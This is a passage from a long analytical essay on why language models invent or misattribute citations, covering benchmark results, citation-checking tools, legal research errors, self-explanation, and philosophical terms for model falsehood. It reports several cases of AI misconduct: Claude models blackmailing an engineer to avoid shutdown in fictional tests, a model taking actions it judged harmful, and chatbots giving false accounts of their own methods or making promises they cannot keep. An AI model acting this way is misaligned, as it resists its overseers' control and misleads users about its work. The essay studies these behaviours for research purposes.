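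Any search index includes some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies addresses from its search results should occasionally cite one. Four of the OpenAI models together produced about 110 broken addresses, and none of those addresses had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models wrote addresses without getting them from a search, though they couldn't inspect the systems. A citation from a model with a search tool may therefore still come from its parameters.

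More searching didn't reliably lower the rate of invented web addresses. Google's agent gave 113 addresses per question and had the highest rate, while OpenAI's gave 41 and had one of the lowest.

### A checker that the model can call

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a small program that runs the same kind of test on any address. While answering 435 questions, the models could call the program and replace any address that failed. The share of confirmed broken addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

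The real improvement may be smaller. The program couldn't classify between 10 and 20 percent of the addresses, and a browser check of similar ones suggests that about a tenth of those lead nowhere, which would add one or two percentage points to the share of dead addresses. The figures from before the correction also seem to cover every page the search tools returned, and a model normally cites only some of these.

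A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but often failed to act on its verdicts, even though they were in its context. It kept proposing addresses that the checker had flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5 percent of the addresses in its final answers were still broken. A model can therefore obey an instruction to check every address without using the results to decide what to cite.

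### Research tools for lawyers

Companies that sell legal research tools connected language models to databases of real cases partly to prevent invented citations. Demir recounts a test of such tools that Varun Magesh and colleagues published in 2025. Some makers had advertised their tools as free of hallucinations, but the tools gave faulty answers to between 17 and 33 percent of the queries. The products have changed since then, so these figures don't describe what lawyers use now.

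Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report newer figures in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, but for systems built in a laboratory. They combined two search methods with four language models and asked 317 questions about the European Union's data protection regulation and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the law, between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. The best system, which used GPT-5, had rates of 8 percent for the civil code and 20 percent for the regulation, though fewer than 2 percent of its individual claims lacked support. These figures are rough, because a second count came out higher than the first for several systems, even though it was meant to include only claims that contradict the evidence.

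The more recent evidence on commercial tools is anecdotal. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) complained that the AI assistants of Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases, often cite cases that do not support the principle in question. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court dealt with filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. These reports suggest that the fault persists, but they don't show how common it is.

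### Real sources that don't support the claim

The cases that the public defender complained about exist, so citing them doesn't break the rule against inventing sources. But people ask for real sources so they can rely on them, and a real source is no help if it doesn't support the claim. The purpose of the rule therefore requires sources that support the claim, even though its wording doesn't mention this.

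*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the citation errors in American court filings into five kinds: a case that doesn't exist, a case name paired with another case's reference, a wrong page, an altered quotation, and a real case that doesn't support the claim. Demir cites a public database of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which the authority must also support the claim for the right jurisdiction and date.

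Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured existence and support separately. They required models to cite a source for every factual claim in a conversation. An automatic judge then looked for each source, read the full text where it could, and decided whether the source was real and whether it supported the claim. For research questions, the percentages of claims that failed were:

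| Model | Bad reference, no search | Bad reference, with search | Unsupported, no search | Unsupported, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 6.4 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 7.0 | 83.9 | 29.5 |

Search removed about four fifths of the bad references from both models, but less than a third of GPT-5.2's unsupported claims. The judge agreed with human annotators in 97 percent of cases on existence and 88 percent on support, so its decisions on support are less certain. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models often couldn't open PDFs, the format in which most papers appear, which would put them in the position of someone who cites a paper after reading only the abstract.

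Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar gap in research reports. Among the eleven leading commercial models they tested, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. Support fell as the researchers let the models search more. With at most 2 tool calls, about 80 percent of the claims by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had support. With up to 150, support fell to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still worked.

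These figures probably understate the level of support. The researchers' program applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, so it could count a sentence as unsupported when the citation belonged only to a later one. The judge, another language model, also counted uncertain cases as unsupported. If reports based on more searching had longer uncited passages, the way the program applied citations could explain part of the fall.

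A model may cite a source that supports a claim without having used that source to produce the claim. Rao and colleagues mention work by Jonas Wallat and others in which, for up to 57 percent of the citations from systems with retrieval, the model had produced the statement from its parameters and then attached a document that seemed to match. People also write a sentence first and look for a reference afterwards. This is consistent with the instruction not to invent sources, and it can be harmless if they read the source and change the sentence if the source contradicts it.

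### Following the rule and having it enforced

Developers can leave the checking to the model, with or without an instruction, or have other software insert the references.

In one experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch told GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find each paper, fetch its record with a lookup program and return that record. The models called the program for 98.5 percent of the papers. The share of fully correct references rose from 46.1 to 69.2 percent for GPT-5 and from 53.0 to 70.4 percent for Claude, but the models also introduced errors into 4.8 percent of the fields that had been correct. Because the models received the program and the instruction together, the experiment doesn't show how much the instruction contributed.

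When software fetched the record and the model only had to correct its earlier reference, the model spoiled just 0.8 percent. This comparison favours the software, however, because the lookup seems to have started from the paper's known address or identifier, and because the researchers had used the same lookup program to establish many of the correct answers.

Models also search when the prompt doesn't tell them to. Rao and Callison-Burch's original prompt only asked for the reference, but with search available, the three models used it for 97.4 percent of the papers. GPT-5 skipped it 49 times, 48 of them for famous papers. It also consulted about twice as many sources for obscure and recent papers as for famous ones. When it didn't search, GPT-5 got 85.1 percent of the fields right, compared with 91.7 percent for famous papers overall. A researcher who looks up only the doubtful references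 behaves similarly and can be just as overconfident about the others.

Szeider proposed taking the writing of references away from the model altogether. The system uses DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and works like a shopping basket:

1. The model searches DBLP for a fragment such as "Devlin paper from 2018" and chooses a record.
2. It passes only the record's database key to another program, along with a short label for the reference.
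3. That program fetches the record directly from DBLP and adds it to a collection. If the key is invalid, the model gets an error message and can try again.
4. At the end, the program writes the collection to a file and gives the model only the file's location. The author names and titles in the file never pass through the model.

Szeider tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague descriptions of papers, three times each:

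| Result (%) | Web search only | Model writes the DBLP reference | Software writes the DBLP reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Incomplete | 16.4 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| Wrong details | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Not found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

All the papers came from DBLP, which also supplied the correct answers, so web search was at a disadvantage. The two columns that use DBLP are a fairer comparison. They show that keeping the model from writing the reference removes incomplete entries but doesn't improve the choice of paper, which was wrong about as often in both.

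Software of this kind ensures that every reference in the file matches a DBLP record, whether or not the model would have invented one. The file is therefore no evidence that the model follows the source rule. In Quine's terms, the rule guided the programmer. In the remaining steps, the model can still follow the rule by leaving out a paper it can't find, or break it by substituting another real one. When the model has to check references itself, a real reference is better evidence that it follows the rule, provided that a failed check would have changed the reply. GPT-5-nano often didn't meet this condition.

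An outside check can also catch some wrong choices of source. Demir accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a second, much cheaper model picked the same ruling. This cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of passages, but the share of passages sent to a person for review even though the right ruling was available rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work. Liu and colleagues' best checker, built on GPT-5, caught 84.4 percent of citation errors but needed an average of 15 steps for each short excerpt. Its scores also imply that more than half of its alarms were false.

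People use reference software too. A researcher who lets a program such as Zotero insert a reference can't misspell the author's name. We would still say that this researcher follows the rule against inventing sources. They probably chose the program because they wanted correct references, they would look papers up by hand if it broke down, and they are responsible for the list either way. In Szeider's experiment, the developer chose the software and the model used what it had. A closer parallel would be a model that could either write references itself or have software insert them, and that chose the software more often when the user had asked for real sources only.

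## Stating the rule, explaining it and acting on it

When users complain about an invented source, chatbots often reply that they will check every reference from now on. A chatbot can write this even if it has no way to check references, so the reply does not show that it has grasped the rule. Users may think it does because a careful researcher would write much the same.

### Two apologies and a promise

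In *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, Davis (2023) describes asking ChatGPT whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles. ChatGPT mentioned a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that had supposedly found 9 percent more citations for tweeted articles. Davis knows the research but had never heard of the study. He searched for 20 minutes and asked an editor at *Science*, who hadn't heard of it either. When Davis asked for the source, ChatGPT apologised and said it could not find any such study. When he asked what caused the mistake, it said its training data ended in 2021.

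Neither reply describes what happened. ChatGPT had no web search at the time, so it could not have looked for the study. Outdated training data might explain why a model misses a new study, but not why it describes one that doesn't exist. Two of Davis's readers reported other answers from ChatGPT. One had asked about a quotation that didn't appear in the book, and ChatGPT replied that it did make up quotations. The other asked whether it had made up several papers, and it replied that it never did that.

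Two years later, ChatGPT gave a better explanation. In Tax Research UK's *Chat GPT a word of warning* (2025), the accounting professor Richard Murphy recounts asking it for one of his old blog posts and ten others on the same theme, with web addresses. Some of the titles didn't sound like his. He checked three, and none existed. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that it had generated plausible titles from his usual themes and positions without checking that the posts were real. It also promised, "I'll verify every reference directly against your blog".

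Of the six tests for following a rule, this exchange comes closest to the one about correcting one's own breaches. But Murphy asked only about posts he already knew were missing, so the exchange doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have maintained that a real one existed.

### What it would take to keep the promise

ChatGPT's promise, like an instruction from the user, could influence later replies only until the conversation ended. A model without search could not have kept the promise even that long, because it could not consult the blog.

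One of Murphy's readers doubted that ChatGPT would keep its promise. Murphy answered that it would, because he would ask it to, and that it also learns. In another comment, he said that he now adds a line about the problem to all his queries. That line puts the rule back into the context every time, which the promise can't do. Companies may also train later models on users' conversations, but this is an unreliable way to pass on a promise made to one person.

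Some chatbots have a memory feature, which saves notes from earlier conversations and adds them to the context of later ones. If the software saves the promise, the model receives it as a standing instruction in later conversations.

| What the chatbot has | What can become of the promise |
|---|---|
| No memory or search | It lapses with the conversation, and the model can't check anything before then |
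| Memory only | It comes back, but the model can only go by what it learned in training |
| Search only | The model can keep it until the conversation ends |
| Memory and search | The model can keep it in later conversations too, if it searches and acts on the results |

The last condition matters, as GPT-5-nano showed when it kept proposing web addresses that a checking program had already rejected.

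People also need a memory and a catalogue to keep such a promise, and they often forget it. But if a researcher knew they would remember nothing of today's conversation by tomorrow, and promised an editor to check every reference in future without mentioning this, the editor could fairly call the promise careless or insincere. ChatGPT's reply to Murphy didn't mention any such limit. A more accurate reply would have offered to check references for the rest of the conversation and suggested that he repeat the instruction next time. The wording of the promise is therefore some evidence that the model was reproducing what people write after a mistake, without adapting it to its own situation.

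### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Models also fail to apply rules they can state in tasks that need neither memory nor search. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can apply concepts they define correctly. GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

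Mancoridis and colleagues explain why this matters as follows:

1. One could misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but people do so in only a few, and consistently. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
2. A few well-chosen questions are therefore enough to test a person. The researchers call a minimal set of questions that only someone who understands the concept can answer correctly a keystone set, S.
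3. Let f*(x) be the correct verdict on an example x, and f(x) the verdict of the person or model under test. For people, if f(x) = f*(x) for everything in S, then f = f* everywhere.
4. A model might misunderstand in ways that no person does. It can then agree with f* on all of S and still depart from it elsewhere. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages with nothing behind their façades.

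"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models were first asked to define each concept, and they did so correctly 94.2 percent of the time. They then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce their own examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The table shows how often the models failed each task after defining the concept correctly.

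| Task | Best model | Average | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 24 | 28 | 33 |
| Producing examples | 23 | 40 | 62 |
| Editing examples | 29 | 40 | 52 |

The published figures for judging examples are twice as high because the researchers scaled them so that pure guessing would count as 100 percent. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this inflates the results. But the post halves the figures for all three tasks, when the researchers had doubled only those for judging examples.

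The post's main objection is that the researchers didn't give people the same tasks. Students memorise definitions for exams without being able to use them, and some people can give good examples of a concept they can't define. Mancoridis and colleagues reply only that people who understand the concepts wouldn't make the mistakes they saw.

That is convincing for the rhyme. Almost any fluent English speaker who could explain the ABAB scheme would know not to rhyme "out" with "soft". It is less convincing for psychological biases, where the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum on which people ask whether they are overreacting. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy may still disagree with an expert about whether a stranger's story is an example of it. In another of the paper's examples, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if one's father and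 the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers, but then failed to agree with its own answer. Plenty of people who know what a second cousin is would get confused there too. The study therefore shows that these models could define a concept correctly and still fail to use it, but it does not show how much larger this gap is than in people.

The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a counterexample of a concept, and then, in a separate query, to judge what they had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 percent of cases, while o3-mini, which was trained to reason before it answers, did so in under 2 percent. This kind of inconsistency therefore varies widely between models, and all the models in the study are now old.

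A model can also correctly judge an action to be harmful and take it anyway. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replays of a security test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 frequently took actions that it said, when asked directly, would harm real people. This shows that the model's stated judgement didn't control what it did. It doesn't show that the model failed to understand the harm, since people also do things they would call wrong if asked.

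### Separate mechanisms for explaining and doing

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the failed rhyme to a "knowing-doing gap" and concludes that models' understanding in use is real but uneven. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) offers an explanation for the unevenness. When people understand something, they can usually explain it, do it, and spot mistakes in it, and the principles they cite usually guide what they do. Teachers rely on this when they take a good explanation as a sign of competence. In a language model, separate mechanisms may support these abilities, and several mechanisms of varying quality contribute to every token.

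They compare a network to a jury with no foreman, whose members are replaced every day and leave notes for the next panel. Some notes are excellent and others are guesses, but the jury has to return one verdict. A poor verdict doesn't prove that no juror understood the case. One who did may have been absent, stayed silent, worked from a garbled account of the facts, lost the vote or run out of time.

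Some experiments have found that networks can make mistakes even when they contain a mechanism that gets the answer right. In a study by Daking Rai and others that Queloz and Beckmann cite, models made mistakes in balancing parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When the researchers amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 percent. Other researchers found a mechanism that correctly judges whether an argument is valid, but is outweighed by mechanisms that respond to whether its premises are plausible. People similarly tend to accept a bad argument more readily when they believe its conclusion.

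Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold on the output. Depth is how accurate and general the model's mechanisms are, and hold is how reliably the right mechanisms take effect. GPT-4 could often tell, when asked, that a title it had just produced was invented. On this account, whatever it had learned about real and invented papers had too weak a hold on its reference lists.

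This could make it too easy to credit a model with understanding, because one can always suppose that it has a good mechanism that other mechanisms outweighed. Queloz and Beckmann partly avoid this problem by saying that a model understands what it is doing in a given case only if the mechanism controls the output. Someone who credits a model with hidden understanding also has to find the mechanism, as Rai and colleagues did. A correct statement of the rule isn't enough, because a model can produce one without the mechanism.

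### Explaining one's own behaviour

Anthropic's researchers, in the work that also described how Claude recognises familiar names, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Queloz and Beckmann summarise what they found:

1. One pathway uses stored associations to estimate that the sum is somewhere around 92.
2. Another looks only at the final digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the answer ends in 5.
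3. Together these leave 95 as the answer.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method that schools teach: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. Nothing in the analysis suggested that it had used this method.

The false explanation shows that Claude was not reporting what its network had done when it described its method. It doesn't show that Claude fails to understand addition, since the school method and the answer were both correct. Claude could learn to describe the school method from the many texts that explain it, but it could not have learned from any text how its own network adds.

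People do something similar. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. The pair on the far left was chosen by 12 percent, and the pair on the far right by 40 percent. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another experiment, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was well known, or that their mother used it.

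Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by inferring its causes from common ideas about why anyone would behave that way, rather than by observing those causes. Such an explanation can still be correct when the real cause is the one people would ordinarily think of.

ChatGPT gave Davis a wrong explanation in 2023 and Murphy a fairly accurate one in 2025. The difference may be due to the great deal that people wrote in the meantime about chatbots that invent sources. A model could learn from such texts that chatbots generate plausible titles without checking them, and repeat this when a user asks why a reference doesn't exist. The explanation would be right, but like an outsider's guess, it wouldn't be a report of what happened in that particular case.

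One could test whether a model's explanation of an invention depends on the cause by changing the cause and seeing whether the explanation changes too, as Nisbett and Wilson did with the position of the stockings. Ferrando and colleagues made a model invent facts about an unknown basketball player by strengthening a feature for familiar names. If a model explained such an invention in the same words as any other, its explanation would not depend on what had caused the invention.

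People can describe what they did deliberately more reliably than they can describe influences they didn't notice. The shoppers failed to report one such influence, but a researcher who has spent half an hour searching a database can normally say so truthfully. A model with search can also report its searches truthfully, because the queries and results are in its context. A closed-book model that claims to have searched has no such record.

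A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached an answer. Barman and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B often got a sum right after writing out the wrong steps. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra reveals less than that of its predecessor. The written reasoning of newer models may therefore reveal less about why they included a reference or left it out.

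### Training on cases and training on reasons

Someone who knows what a rule is for can apply it to cases that nobody mentioned. A student who understands that readers use references to check claims will see that the rule against inventing papers also covers quotations and court opinions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable experiment at Anthropic, on serious misconduct rather than citations. In fictional scenarios, Claude models had sometimes made harmful choices, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it still made a harmful choice in three such scenarios.

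| Added training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also gives ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers wanted examples that included reasons, so they added an instruction to the system prompt of the model generating them, for instance to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. They removed the instruction before training. The examples generated with the instruction discussed why an action was right or wrong more than those generated without it, although the AI acted well in both sets.

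The advice conversations were the least like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. But they worked as well as a set 28 times as large of dilemmas similar to the test, and the model trained on them did best in a broader check for misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas similar to the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. In very different situations, though, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

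The result depended on the quality of the advice. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the model still made harmful choices 19 percent of the time. But the rewriting could also have improved the recommended action, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Comparing the sets of similar dilemmas isolates it better, because the AI avoided the harmful choice in all of them.

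Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and worried that the models might learn to recite it without acting on it. The models that recalled the constitution best also tended to resort to blackmail least, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had partly absorbed its content. This evidence is limited, because training on more documents could have improved recall and reduced blackmail for separate reasons. The models also answered differently depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, much as an employee might recite the company's values but hold other views.

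OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains models to reason explicitly about the text of a rule:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety rules, and writes out reasoning that refers to the rules before it answers.
2. Another model, which can also see the rules, grades the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers train the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it has to recall them.
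4. In a further stage of training, a grader that can see the rules rewards answers that comply with them.

OpenAI reported that models trained in this way were harder to trick into harmful answers and also refused fewer harmless requests. The second result suggests that the models were applying the rules with some discrimination, since a model that had merely become more cautious would have refused more harmless requests too. The method also produces what looks like Kant's derivation of an action from the idea of a law. As with Qwen3-32B's sums, it is an open question whether the written derivation leads to the answer.

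Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey, who works at the same company, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the paper's finding that training on reasons carried over better than training on similar cases, because Kutasov and colleagues tested this on a limited set of tests and mostly in older or smaller models. In one of their scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which shows how narrow the effect of training can be.

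People wouldn't pass a strict test of this kind either. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal, and found that honesty in one situation only weakly predicted honesty in another. A child who cheats at games but not in exams can still understand what cheating is, though that understanding might influence the child's behaviour less in some situations than in others. The same might be true of a model. The dependence on a name is stranger, since what a story calls an AI doesn't affect what is wrong with blackmail.

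None of these experiments trained a model on the reasons for the source rule. Such training could not teach a closed-book model which papers exist, but it might change how the model handles sources it is unsure of. A scholar without a library who understands why readers want real sources will mark a half-remembered title as unchecked, even if nobody has suggested doing so. Researchers could train one model on examples of omitted references and another on examples that also explain the omission, then compare how often each marks doubtful court opinions or quotations as unchecked.

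## Which words describe the model's behaviour accurately

The word users choose for an invented reference affects what they expect from the chatbot next. In the OpenAI forum thread *Verify Sources When Citing*, a user complains that GPT-4 "intentionally makes up source references" and cites authors who are "knowingly fictional". The user calls this "extremely unethical". A reply objects that a language model has no internal concept of truth, can't tell whether a paper exists, and understands only which token is likely to come next.

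The complaint would fit a dishonest author, and the reply would fit the word suggestions on a phone. Both writers could see only text citing a paper that doesn't exist, and both went beyond that evidence.

### Five descriptions of one invented reference

Suppose the user who requested three papers on moss told the chatbot not to invent sources, and the third paper turns out not to exist. Here are five things the user might say about it:

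| Description | What would have to be true | What the user would then expect |
|---|---|---|
| "It lied" | The model believed the paper didn't exist and meant to make the user think it did | Under pressure, it will confess or hand over the real source |
| "It ignored my instruction" | The instruction made no difference to the reply | Leaving the instruction out would do no harm |
| "It hallucinated" | A process that normally keeps to the facts briefly broke down | The fault is rare, and the other references are sound |
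| "It does not understand" | The model can't apply the rule, here or elsewhere | It will also fail with quotations and court opinions, and when asked to explain the rule |
| "It only predicts words" | Nothing beyond common word sequences went into the reply | Neither instructions nor questions about the paper will help |

To lie, a speaker must believe that a statement is false and intend to deceive someone with it. Some networks contain signals that partly separate invented references from real ones, but no experiment described so far shows a model producing a reference in order to deceive someone. The forum user mentions that nobody had asked for citations. Another reply offers a simpler explanation, that GPT-4 added them because the kind of text the user wanted normally has them. The sentence "I have checked all three papers" would be a better candidate for a lie if it came from a chatbot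 whose context contains no search. The model's own input would then contain evidence against the sentence, but the intention to deceive would still have to be shown.

One bad reference can't show that a model ignored an instruction. In Naboulsi's experiment, some answers broke the rule even though the instruction clearly reduced invented citations overall. "It broke my instruction" is safer than "it ignored my instruction" because it describes the result without claiming a cause.

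"Hallucinated" is harmless as a technical term for false output. In everyday use, it suggests a lapse in something that usually works, which may lead users to trust the rest of a reference list. But the model produces real and invented references by the same process, and invented ones can make up a large share of the list.

Saying that a model "does not understand" is imprecise because the phrase covers several abilities, and experiments show that a model can have one without another. A model can explain a rule correctly and fail to apply it, or recognise an invented title when asked and still put it in a list. Saying which step went wrong is more informative. For example, the chatbot didn't search, or it searched and cited a paper it hadn't found.

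Language models do predict words, but the last description says that they "only" do so. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call the step from the first claim to the second the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is just linen and cotton and has no value. A sceptic could add the premise that word prediction fully explains everything a model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody has shown this. They add that if the sceptic leaves understanding off the list of things to explain, the sceptic is assuming what the argument was supposed to prove.

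### Indifference to the truth

Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed another word in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They take it from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Hicks and his colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to.

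"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to write text that resembles human text, not to convey truths. On this view, a correct reference is bullshit too, because the program produces it in the same way as an invented one. Whether the output is also hard bullshit depends on whether one can credit the program with something like intentions. The paper objects to "hallucination" because the word suggests that the program misperceived something and tried to report it, when it doesn't perceive anything.

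Post-trained models are arguably not completely indifferent to truth, since Naboulsi's instruction removed a larger share of the invented citations than of the real ones. Some post-training also rewards correct answers directly, so it trains models to do more than imitate style.

A defender of Hicks and his colleagues can answer that these models respond to how familiar a paper is, which is not the same as responding to the truth. A student bluffing in an exam also prefers names that came up in lectures. This answer works well for closed-book models, but less well for a model that looks a paper up, finds nothing and drops the reference, because the paper's absence from the catalogue changed the reply. GPT-5-nano, which often disregarded its checking program, behaved much more like Frankfurt's bullshitter.

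"Bullshit" fits some systems under some conditions, and it is a more useful word for users than "lie" because someone who suspects bullshit will look the paper up rather than question the chatbot about its motives.

### Speaking as if the chatbot had beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way of using words like "believes" and "wants" without first settling what a mind is. He called it the intentional stance, and it means interpreting something's behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent. Applied to the request for papers on moss, it works like this:

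1. Treat the chatbot as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its input. The user wants three papers and would rather have two than an invented third.
3. Work out what it ought to want. A chatbot that serves as an assistant wants to help the user.
4. Predict what such an agent would do. It names the papers it is sure of and explains why there are no more.

Models often don't do what step 4 predicts. One could then revise the interpretation to say that the chatbot cares more about the number three than about the rest of the request, or that it believes the third paper exists. The worry is that, with enough revisions, any behaviour will look rational.

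Defenders of the stance can answer that an interpretation has to predict new behaviour better than its rivals. These two interpretations predict different behaviour. If the chatbot cares mostly about the number, it should invent fewer papers when asked for "up to three papers". If it believes that the paper exists, it should name the same authors when asked about the title in a new conversation.

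*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) defends a stronger view, interpretationism, on which something has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour well, as it does for people but not for apples. The paper's main evidence is that models can use language to refer to things in new ways, which it argues are easier to explain by attributing beliefs and intentions than by describing how the network is built. Such attributions can be useful even though the lower-level explanation exists. However, the paper treats interpretationism as a contested theory of belief, and concludes only that people who give it some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs.

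*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system really is. Dennett made the stronger claim that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable by this strategy. Users don't need to settle the disagreement, because on either view "it believes the paper exists" is only worth saying if it helps to predict what the chatbot will do.

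### When shorthand stops being harmless

Murray Shanahan accepts that people talk this way about machines all the time. Someone may complain that their watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, or that the mail server won't talk to the network. According to *Talking About Large Language Models*, this is harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask the watch to get it right next time.

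People do ask chatbots to get it right next time, and sometimes it works. To the user, this looks like confirmation that somebody has read the instruction and taken it seriously, so the shorthand is riskier with a chatbot than with a watch.

Shanahan compares two answers to a question about which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob, a person, and BOT, a simple chatbot, both answer Burundi. Bob has some idea of who is asking and what she wants to find out, and he could look at a map, ask someone who has been there, or argue the point. BOT can do none of this, but its language model has learned that "Burundi" is likely to follow the question. Shanahan insists that this is different from knowing where Burundi is, though it would be natural to say that both Bob and BOT knew. He accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. In the same way, one could say that a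 closed-book model contains a reference without saying that it knows the paper exists.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) asks when a word is appropriate, not what a model ultimately is. He rejects some readers' interpretation that he was arguing a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and can't have beliefs, and he regrets some of the wording that invited it. That argument would be open to Cappelen and Dever's complaint about "just". Shanahan would find it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of", which is shorter than describing weights and strings.

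Shanahan thinks the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as a system gains abilities. It is least appropriate for the bare network, which does nothing until other software runs it. A chatbot comes next, since it at least behaves in some way, followed by systems that also take in images, retrieve web pages or run programs, and then by robots that move around. The ability to find something out and adjust makes the difference. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over, look inside and report back, and Shanahan regards situations like this as the ones in which the word was originally used.

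A language model would need a camera or a body to check most everyday facts directly. Whether a paper exists is a slightly unusual fact because people also check it by reading text, usually in a catalogue. A chatbot that searches several indexes, finds no record and withdraws the reference is therefore doing something quite close to checking directly. The description "it found that the paper wasn't listed" needs little qualification for such a chatbot, but a closed-book model that uses the same words hasn't found out anything.

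### Beliefs in a weaker sense

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that chatbots can be understood as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that something is true if one can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers doesn't offer the definition as a theory of belief, because most philosophers think such behaviour isn't enough for belief. A quasi-belief may also be a belief, so people can use the term to describe a model's behaviour without taking sides on whether the model has beliefs.

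Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that the notion of quasi-belief covers too much. Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and grants that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has them. Congdon adds that a single sentence telling a model to play a villain can flip its apparent beliefs. He therefore thinks it is more useful to speak of a prediction that depends on the context than of a psychological state.

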